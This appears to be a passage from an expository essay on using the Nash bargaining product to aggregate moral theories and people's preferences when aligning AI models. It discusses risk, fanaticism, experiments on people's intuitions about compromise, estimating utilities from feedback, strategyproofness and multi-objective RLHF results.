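Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection is to how the product handles risk. Suppose an act $A$ leads to (2, 1) or (1, 2) with equal probability, while $B$ always leads to (2, 1). If the units are comparable, expected choiceworthiness ranks them equally. The product ranks $A$ higher, because $A$ has an expected value of 1.5 on each theory, which gives a product of 2.25, compared with 2 for $B$. The product therefore penalizes risk that comes from uncertainty about which theory is true, but not risk that comes from uncertainty about what will happen.

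This caution seems attractive when a donor is torn between poverty relief and animal welfare. Many such donors want to divide their money, and the product can recommend dividing it even if neither cause has diminishing returns. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would then send everything to one cause, unless the two tie. But the product rates a suitably weighted coin toss that sends all the money to one cause or the other just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their money would be just as happy with the coin toss. If they are right, the product recommends dividing the money for a reason that has little to do with why people want to divide it.

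Lloyd isn't sure that he shares this intuition. He objects instead that the product doesn't reliably divide money in proportion to credence. He imagines a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If both theories value money linearly, the product can give global health 60%. But if the value of health spending grows only with the square root of the amount spent, global health gets about 43% when each theory's gains are measured from its worst option, and about 50% when they are measured from a random draw between the theories. He would rather give each theory control of its share of the money and let the theories trade.

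Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that the product violates the independence axiom, on which Harsanyi's theorem relies. They don't count this as an objection in itself, because any real alternative to expected choiceworthiness has to give up some axiom of expected utility theory.

### Small probabilities of enormous stakes

A rule that gives full weight to stakes can let a very unlikely theory determine the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost certain that insects can't suffer. There are about $10^{19}$ insects alive at any time, so even a tiny credence that they suffer makes the expected stakes vast, and Heiyau devotes nearly all her time and money to insects. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "fanaticism".

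Kaczmarek and colleagues count resistance to fanaticism as an advantage of bargaining. Their example is a donor who is confident in a malaria charity but has a slight credence in a religion according to which another charity saves souls from eternal damnation. They point out that scaling up one theory's values doesn't change which option maximizes the Nash product.

That argument covers only the overall size of a theory's numbers. As discussed earlier for catastrophes, an unlikely theory can still win outright if the zero is far worse by its rival's standards. Kaczmarek and colleagues' version protects against this by setting the zero at what would happen if the resources were divided in proportion to credence and each share were spent as its theory recommends. A theory with a credence of one in a million starts with a millionth of the budget, and the rule excludes any deal that is worse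 than that division by another theory's standards.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt agree that the product resists fanaticism somewhat better than expected choiceworthiness, but they don't say whether this counts in its favour. Some philosophers think the fanatical conclusions are correct. Nick Beckstead argues that any theory that avoids them must be objectionably timid, because at some point it rules out accepting a slightly lower probability of success for an arbitrarily larger payoff.

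### A softened verdict and an amended theory

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't insist on Nash's third condition, but they find it compelling that an option everyone would reject should not affect the choice. The grant-making example showed that bargaining and expected choiceworthiness do about equally well on this. They left the question of fanaticism open, and in their 2019 draft they tentatively concluded, based on framing and risk, that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the version published in 2024, they are more neutral and call it an open question which of the two is better.

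Their criticism of the product's coin tosses applies most directly to indivisible choices. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two ways to handle these. The first treats each theory as a bargainer holding a lottery ticket, whose chance of winning equals the person's credence in that theory, and allows deals before the draw. Suppose a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. One theory values all the animals equally, and the other values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe.

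| Action | Equal value | Canary worth a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |

With equal credence in both theories, the draw is worth 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second, so an agreement to block neither shaft is better than the draw on both.

Sometimes no deal is possible. If someone has 10% credence that it is right to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that it is wrong, then under the lottery version they push him one time in ten. The three philosophers disagree about whether that is plausible. In their second version, the person takes the action the lottery would be most likely to select, and so never pushes him.

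Removing the coin toss brings back the problem of stakes. When there are only two options, the second version always follows the theory with more credence, even if the options are almost equally good according to that theory, which has 51%, and the chosen option is catastrophic according to the other, which has 49%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise this objection to the simpler rule of following one's favourite theory. For a language model, it would also mean that a 60% majority decides every such question, which removes the proportional influence that made the product attractive.

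An indifferent party raises a different problem. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who can donate his savings or buy a car. Peter Singer's utilitarianism requires him to donate, while common-sense morality permits either choice. Because the common-sense theory has nothing to gain from a deal, they allow George to donate only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view. They welcome this result because it stops a demanding theory from controlling his life. But the common-sense theory's gain is zero whatever he does, so every Nash product is zero and the formula can't rank his options. Buying the car also isn't Pareto optimal, since the full donation is better under one theory and no worse under the other. If half a model's users needed careful medical answers and the other half didn't care either way, no developer should treat giving those answers as optional.

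### Theories and people

Lloyd applies bargaining to people who disagree about what an AI system should do, but the arguments about moral theories do not all apply equally well to them.

The case for disregarding stakes is in one respect weaker for people than for moral theories. Two moral theories may share no unit of value, whereas hospitals routinely compare how urgently patients need treatment. Such comparisons are rough, but a rule that discards them loses information that most people consider relevant. The worry about fanaticism also changes. It is reasonable to discount the stakes under an unlikely theory because the theory is probably false. But a minority of 1% certainly exists, and if a policy would make its members suffer terribly, their small number doesn't make that suffering doubtful.

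In another respect the case is stronger. People and lobbies can lie about what they value, so protection against inflated claims matters more for them than for theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objection about risk also loses some of its force. Nobody owes fairness to a theory, so it is hard to see why two theories should do equally well, but preferring 1.5 for each person to 2 for one and 1 for the other is an ordinary view about equality. The framing problem applies equally to people, because it comes from the arithmetic.

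### What people choose when the rules disagree

In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine tested which rule better matches people's judgments. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three equal-sized groups, and to choose the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter appointment waits, shorter journeys, extra years of life or cheaper visits.

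In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. For example, one proposal would cut the cost of a visit by $1 for the first group and $101 for each of the other two, and another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has by far the larger product.

Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, or both. Each version had 102 participants, who gave 216 responses to scenarios where the rules disagreed and 132 to scenarios where they agreed.

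| Charts | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose neither | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) | 56 (42%) |
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) | 97 (73%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) | 85 (64%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) | 100 (76%) |

The charts don't seem to have pushed people towards the product, since support for it was highest with the chart designed to display the sum. They did help people understand the task. Without them, only 42% chose the option that both rules favoured, when guessing would have given 33%, so the first row probably contains a lot of noise. People also preferred the product in a second set of scenarios, which had benefits from 1 to 101 and no charts.

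The researchers also compared the product with the worst-off rule and with a sum that subtracts a penalty for the gaps between groups. Participants preferred the product's choice to the worst-off rule's. They also preferred it to the penalised sum's choice at every penalty size where the two choices differed. At two penalty sizes the choices never differed, so a sum with a suitable penalty predicts the same choices as the product. The researchers don't suppose that people multiply in their heads.

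These results show that people dislike inequality, but not that they support the product in particular. A dollar or a day meant the same for every group, and every benefit was measured from zero, so the problem of incomparable scales never arose. One way to test this would be to give one group its benefit in minutes and another in dollars, then check whether people's choices change when the minutes become hours.

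The experiment also provides little evidence about stakes as unequal as those in the opening example. With benefits of 1, 51 and 101, the two rules can strictly disagree only when one proposal gives everyone 51 and another gives one group 1 and the others 101. Choosing the equal proposal gives one group 50 more and the others 100 less in total, so the loss is twice the gain. In the opening example, the loss is more than 37 times the gain, and people who accept a loss of twice the gain may well reject that.

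Even a supporter of the sum rule might choose the equal proposal, because a saving of $101 may be worth less than twice as much as a saving of $51. If the value of a saving is the square root of its dollar amount, the equal proposal has the larger total value, about 21.4 against 21.1.

Moore, Choi and Levine also estimated how often the choice of rule matters by applying both rules to three existing datasets. The rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (1.5%) from Value Kaleidoscope, which lists values for and against actions in everyday dilemmas. They disagreed in 3 of 291 cases (1%) from NLPositionality, a collection of judgments by people from different backgrounds, and in 89 of 12,600 (0.7%) from the Moral Machine, which is about whom a self-driving car should spare. The researchers call these figures ballpark estimates because the rate depends heavily on how the data are converted into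 numbers. In their randomly generated scenarios, the rate was 17%.

They knew of only one earlier experiment that compared the two rules. In that 1993 study, Ken Binmore and colleagues found it harder to steer participants towards the sum's answer. There appears to be no later experiment that compares the rules directly, and none that varies the units.

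## Utilities learned from feedback

The guarantees described so far treat each party's utilities as known, but a developer has only estimates. Suppose there are $M$ parties, every estimate is within $e$ of the truth, and the model maximises the product of the estimates. If the policy may randomise and no estimate is negative, each party gets at least $1/M$ of its best estimated utility. Its true utility may be $e$ below the estimate, and its true best may be $e$ above the estimated best, so

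$$V_m\ \ge\ \frac{V_m^{\max}}{M}-\Big(1+\frac1M\Big)e.$$

With two parties whose best utility is 1, an error of 0.05 lowers the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.425. With 100 parties, the guarantee is 0.01, so an error of 0.01 eliminates it.

Errors that small require a lot of data. If a party compares two responses $n$ times and values them about equally, the fitted difference in reward has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt n$, because the win rate's standard error is $1/(2\sqrt n)$ and, near an even split, the win rate changes by about 1/4 per unit of reward. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 400 comparisons of a single pair of responses, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 40,000.

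### Choosing by the worst plausible product

Zhong and colleagues try to reduce the data needed and to guard against the errors that remain. In their model, party $m$'s reward for response $a$ to prompt $s$ is $\theta_m\cdot\phi(s,a)+C_0$. Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of $d$ features, which could come from the inner layers of a pretrained model, $\theta_m$ holds the party's weights on those features, and $C_0$ is the constant that keeps utilities positive. They assume that everyone's weights come from a much smaller number $r$ of shared concerns. For example, all parties might care about caution, brevity and tone, but to different degrees. The algorithm has three steps:

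1. Estimate the shared concerns and every party's weights together, by finding the values that make all the recorded choices most probable.
2. Build a confidence set for each party, containing all the weights that remain plausible given its comparisons. The set is narrow for features that the party's comparisons tested often and wide for those they hardly tested.
3. Score each policy by the lowest Nash product that any weights in these sets would give it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

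Since utilities are positive and each party has its own set of plausible values, the lowest product comes from multiplying the lowest value in each set. Suppose two parties' estimated utilities are 0.6 ± 0.05 and 0.5 ± 0.05 under policy P, and 0.6 ± 0.05 and 0.6 ± 0.3 under policy Q. Q has the higher estimated product (0.36 to 0.30), but the algorithm chooses P because its worst-case product is higher (0.25 to 0.17).

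This caution can also shift influence between parties. Suppose policies can divide one unit of utility between two parties in any proportion, but the second party's comparisons are so uninformative that the algorithm deducts 0.2 from its utility under every policy. If the first party gets $x$, the algorithm maximises $x(0.8-x)$, so the second party gets 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would get without the deduction. The deduction makes a utility of 0.2 count as zero for the second party, and maximising the product favours parties that appear close to zero.

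Let $J$ be the geometric mean of the parties' true utilities, $\pi^*$ the policy that maximises it among those with one fixed response per prompt, and $\hat\pi$ the policy the algorithm chooses. Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\left(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac M\delta\right)}.$$

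- $n$ is the number of comparisons from each party. Halving the bound takes four times as many.
- $r^2$ reflects the difficulty of estimating one party's weights on the shared concerns.
- $d\,r^2\log d/M$ is the cost of finding those concerns among the $d$ features, which the $M$ parties share.
- $\log(M/\delta)$ is the price of having all the confidence sets hold at once.
- $C^*$ measures coverage. It is large if some party's comparisons reveal little about the kind of responses the best policy would give.

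Estimating each party separately would replace the bracket with roughly $d$. With 4,096 features, 5 shared concerns and 1,000 parties, the bracket is about 890, so joint estimation helps considerably. With only 10 parties it is about 85,000, and the bound is worse than the one for separate estimates. The theorem also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$, so the 1,000 parties together would need to supply far more than 4 million comparisons.

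Zhong and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation with 24 parties, three prompts and nine possible responses. The parties fell into three clusters with different preferences, and the minimum number of comparisons per party ranged from 150 to 3,000. Joint estimation came closer to the best Nash product than separate estimation at every sample size. Fitting a single reward to the pooled data left a large gap that more data did not close.

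When there are many parties, the geometric mean of their utilities can be close to its maximum even if one party could still gain a lot. For example, if the mean for 100 parties is 1% below its maximum, raising one party's utility by 173% without affecting the others would only bring the mean up to the maximum, since $(1/0.99)^{100}\approx2.73$. Zhong and colleagues' bound on such one-sided improvements therefore grows in proportion to the number of parties, $M$.

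### Parties close to zero

Zhong and colleagues prove the same bound for the sum rule and the worst-off rule, apart from the constant factor. That factor matters for the product because an error of $e$ in a utility of $v$ changes its logarithm by about $e/v$. An error of 0.01 is 2% of a utility of 0.5 but 50% of a utility of 0.02.

Suppose policy P is worth 0.6 to one party and 0.02 to another, while policy Q is worth 0.4 and 0.04. Q has the larger product, 0.016 to 0.012. If the developer estimates the second party's utility as 0.03 under both policies, each estimate is off by only 0.01, but P now has the larger product, 0.018 to 0.012. The sum rule selects P by a wide margin with either set of utilities.

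The error in the geometric mean can be far larger than the error in any one party's estimated utility. If nine parties have a utility of 1 and the tenth has 0, the geometric mean is 0. If the developer estimates the tenth party's utility as 0.001, the estimated geometric mean is $0.001^{1/10}\approx0.5$.

A lower limit on utilities controls this. Let every true utility $x_m$ and every estimate $y_m$ lie between $\varepsilon$ and $B$, and suppose the estimates have the larger geometric mean (otherwise swap the two). The ratio of the geometric means is the geometric mean of the ratios $y_m/x_m$, so it is at most their average, which is at most $1+\frac{1}{M\varepsilon}\sum_m|y_m-x_m|$. The true geometric mean is at most $B$, so the two differ by at most

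$$\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M|y_m-x_m|.$$

The average error can therefore grow by a factor of up to $B/\varepsilon$. If utilities run from 0 to 1 before the developer adds a constant $C$, this factor is $(1+C)/C$, which is 101 for $C = 0.01$, 11 for $C = 0.1$ and 2 for $C = 1$. A constant of 1 thus makes the product easy to estimate, but in the earlier example with groups of 60, 30 and 10 people, it also removed the product's protection for minorities, because the model always gave the majority's answer.

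The constant also makes the result depend on how consistently annotators choose. In the Bradley–Terry model, people who choose less consistently get smaller fitted rewards, even if they care just as much. Suppose two parties want opposite things, with utilities of $x$ and $1-x$, and the developer adds 1 to each. If both choose equally consistently, each gets 1/2. If the second party's fitted rewards are half as large, the rule maximises $(1+x)(1.5-0.5x)$, which gives that party nothing. Measuring each party's gain over an actual response avoids this, because halving one party's rewards then halves the whole product and doesn't change which option maximises it.

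Training adds a problem of its own. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that a small training step on a combined score $s$ changes the expected value of reward $r_m$ by about the step size times the covariance of $r_m$ and $s$. For the product, $s=\sum_j r_j/V_j$. If A is worth 1 to one party and 0 to another, C is the reverse, and the model gives A with probability $p$, the covariance for A's supporters is

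$$p(1-p)\left(\frac1p-\frac1{1-p}\right)=1-2p.$$

On average, then, the step towards A remains large even when A is very rare. But the model learns only from responses it samples. If it gives A 1% of the time, a batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of containing no A, and such a batch provides no signal to move towards A. When A does appear, its weight is about 100, so the party furthest behind gets help in rare, large steps.

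### Who counts as one party

The algorithm learns a single reward for each party. When a party is a group of people, the developer is again pooling the preferences of people who may disagree.

Suppose one person values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and a second person values them the other way around. If a developer merges the two into one party by averaging their utilities, that party has a utility of 1/2 whatever the model does. Now add a third person, who values A at 0.51 and B at 0.50. With three separate parties, maximizing the Nash product makes the model answer A about 50.2% of the time. With the first two merged, the third person's slight preference determines the answer, so the model always answers A, or always B if that preference is reversed.

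Averaging within parties applies the sum rule inside each one and the product only between them. The outcome therefore depends on whether the parties reflect the real disagreement. Suppose 60% of the population values only A and 40% values only B, and the developer treats two regions of equal size as the parties:

| Parties | Share of A |
|---|---|
| Each person separately | 60% |
| One region 90% for A, the other 30% | 81% |
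| Both regions 60% for A | 100% |

In the last row, both parties have the same average utilities, so the product gives the same result as the sum rule and the minority gets nothing. Dividing people by country, age or sex protects a minority only if opinions divide along the same lines.

Finer divisions avoid this but leave fewer comparisons for each party. With $N$ comparisons in total, $n=N/M$, and the term $r^2/n$ in the bound becomes $Mr^2/N$. A developer could instead infer the groups from people's choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, but must still decide how many groups to look for. Zhong and colleagues take the parties and their weights as given and leave uncertain or overlapping membership to future work.

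### Feedback from people who want to win

People who know how a developer will use their answers may not answer honestly. A method is strategyproof if no one can do better by answering dishonestly, whatever everyone else reports. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the sum version of Zhong and colleagues' algorithm is strategyproof.

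They don't analyse the Nash product, but it has the same weakness. In an earlier example, a party gained by understating how much it valued a compromise. Annotators can misreport how much they value a response without reversing a preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who values one response 0.2 more than another picks it about 55% of the time. By picking it 99% of the time, that person makes the difference look like 4.6.

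Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one dishonest person can destroy nearly all the benefit under the sum rule. In their construction, the bad response has a trait that nobody really cares about, and the liar claims to care about it enormously. A small change makes the construction work against the product too. Suppose rewards can't exceed 1 in absolute value, the developer adds 1.1 to all of them, and the model must give a single response:

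| | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| True value to each of ten honest parties | 0.1 | 0 |
| True value to the liar | 0 | 0.001 |
| Value the liar reports | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Product if everyone is honest | **6.8** | 2.9 |
| Product with the false report | 2.5 | **4.7** |

The false report reduces the total true utility from 1 to 0.001. Even if the model could randomise, it would give the good response only about 17% of the time.

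Preventing such lies limits the average utility a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ people, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the highest possible average utility, however much data it has. Their proof uses Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting with lotteries, which implies that a strategyproof method must be a random mixture of rules that always follow one particular person and rules that only choose between two fixed options.

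Suppose each of $k$ people has a different favourite option that they value at 1, everyone values one compromise at 0.99, and all other values are almost zero. Many other options could have been the compromise. Rules that follow one person never choose the compromise, and rules limited to two options can't cover every possible compromise. The average utility is therefore about $1/k$, whereas the compromise would give 0.99.

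The theorem concerns average utility, but this example extends it to the product. A geometric mean is never larger than the average, so a strategyproof method's geometric mean is also at most about $1/k$ here, while the compromise achieves 0.99. With ten people, honesty costs about nine-tenths of the achievable value on either measure. (A large constant added to everyone's utilities would make the proportional loss look smaller.)

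However, the loss need not reduce anyone's minimum share. If each person has a single favourite, letting a randomly chosen person decide is strategyproof and gives everyone at least $1/k$ of their best utility, the same guarantee the product gives individuals. But this method never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their own.

Kleine Buening and colleagues partly avoid the trade-off by assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Their method takes the median of people's estimated weights on each feature, then chooses a cautious policy based on those medians. If three people give length weights of −1, 2 and 5, the median is 2, and it stays 2 if the last person claims 500 instead. Sampling errors can still give people some reason to lie, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ if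 each person's comparisons cover the possible policies well.

In practice, making an answer more cautious often makes it less direct, so features may not be independent. The median also does not guarantee proportionality. If 60% of people want more caution and 40% want less, the median weight on caution is positive, and the model becomes as cautious as possible. Nor does using the median always maximize average utility. If 80% of people give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 20% give it a weight of 1, the median is −0.1 but the average is 0.12, so the method removes a feature that would raise average utility.

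Other researchers have proposed paying annotators in ways that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this often impractical. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also cites work on adjusting how much weight each annotator gets.

### What researchers have tried on language models

Zhong and colleagues tested the Nash product itself, but only in simulations without a language model. Blair and Larson tested it with simulated people on a small tree of statements, but switched to the worst-off rule to write actual consensus statements.

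Training language models on a welfare function predates both works. In 2022, Michiel Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned language models to find agreement among people with different preferences, using the family of welfare functions that runs from the sum to the worst-off rule, with the product in between. Their work is a precedent for using the family as a whole, but it isn't evidence for the product in particular.

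Training on a rule like the product takes a lot of computation because each party's weight changes as the model changes. In 2025, Nuoya Xiong and Aarti Singh addressed this problem with a method based on projections, which Zhong and colleagues describe as a way to avoid optimising each non-linear welfare function from scratch. The method is general and could reduce the computation needed to use the product, but its efficiency has no bearing on whether the product is the right rule. Cai and colleagues group the method with Zhong and colleagues' algorithm and warn that the behaviour of such methods depends strongly on the welfare function chosen.

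Two studies from the University of California, Irvine compare rules for combining groups' rewards, but neither includes the Nash product. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B-it on 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys, treating each country as a group. The model had to predict how people would divide among the possible answers, or rank the answers by popularity. A small preference model for each country scored the predictions, and a central server combined the scores without seeing any country's raw data.

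The study compared four ways of combining the groups' scores: the average, the lowest score, the highest score and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with poor past scores. Its fairness index is 1 when all groups have the same score and falls as the scores spread out. With the adaptive rule, the index reached about 0.99 on two measures of accuracy, compared with 0.83 to 0.98 across all measures for the model before reinforcement learning. However, the adaptive rule switches to a plain average whenever the index is at least 0.9, so the two rules started out identical on the measures where the model began above that level.

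*APPA*, from April 2026, develops the adaptive rule further and tests it on three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, using the international surveys and a set of American ones. It reports gains over plain averaging of up to 28% for the worst-served group. On the international prediction task, Gemma-2-2B with the adaptive rule reached an average score of 0.861 and a lowest group score of 0.843, both better than under the other two rules.

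The adaptive rule did not always perform best. With Qwen3-0.6B on the American surveys, using the lowest score gave a higher average than the adaptive rule, 0.823 to 0.780. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked answers from the same surveys, using the lowest score raised the worst-served group's score slightly, from 0.285 to 0.294, but lowered the average from 0.499 to 0.434.

Like the product, the adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that are behind, but the amounts differ greatly. If two groups have past scores of 0.6 and 0.8, the adaptive rule gives the first 7.4 times the weight of the second, while the product would give it only 1.33 times the weight. Once the groups' scores are close enough, the adaptive rule weights every group equally. It therefore shifts between nearly the worst-off rule and the sum rule, depending on how far apart the scores are.

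These surveys might not show a difference between the product and the average anyway. At the scores Gemma-2-2B reached, the product would give the worst-served group only about 2% more weight than a typical one. Both studies also combine scores separately for each question, so groups can't trade a question they care little about for one that matters more to them. And a group's score measures how well the model predicts the group's answers, not how much the group would benefit from the model's behaviour.

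The experiment closest to Nash's rule among these has training objectives in place of people. Lu and Jiang compared nine existing ways of training a language model to be accurate, clear and concise at the same time. One of them, Nash-MTL (Navon and colleagues, 2022), treats each training update as a bargain among the objectives, where the disagreement point is leaving the model unchanged. If $g_m$ is the direction that improves objective $m$ fastest, Nash-MTL looks for an update $\Delta$ of limited size that maximises $\sum_m\log(g_m\cdot\Delta)$. This maximises the product of the objectives' immediate gains, not the product of the levels they finally reach.

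On mathematics problems, Nash-MTL improved all three objectives with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With two Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak, as did that of every other existing method except one that failed to learn the task. A small enough Nash-MTL update should improve every objective, so the decline suggests that larger steps, or directions estimated from a limited sample, can undo the benefit of a fair bargain.

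Training instability that occurs with any objective explains only part of the decline. When Lu and Jiang trained one of the Qwen2.5 models for accuracy alone, its accuracy fell about 6 points from its peak, compared with 14 when they trained it on a fixed weighted sum of all three objectives. The same could happen to a group of people whose reward is harder to improve than everyone else's. But these experiments can't show whether people would get a fair share of influence, because fairness doesn't apply to an objective like brevity.
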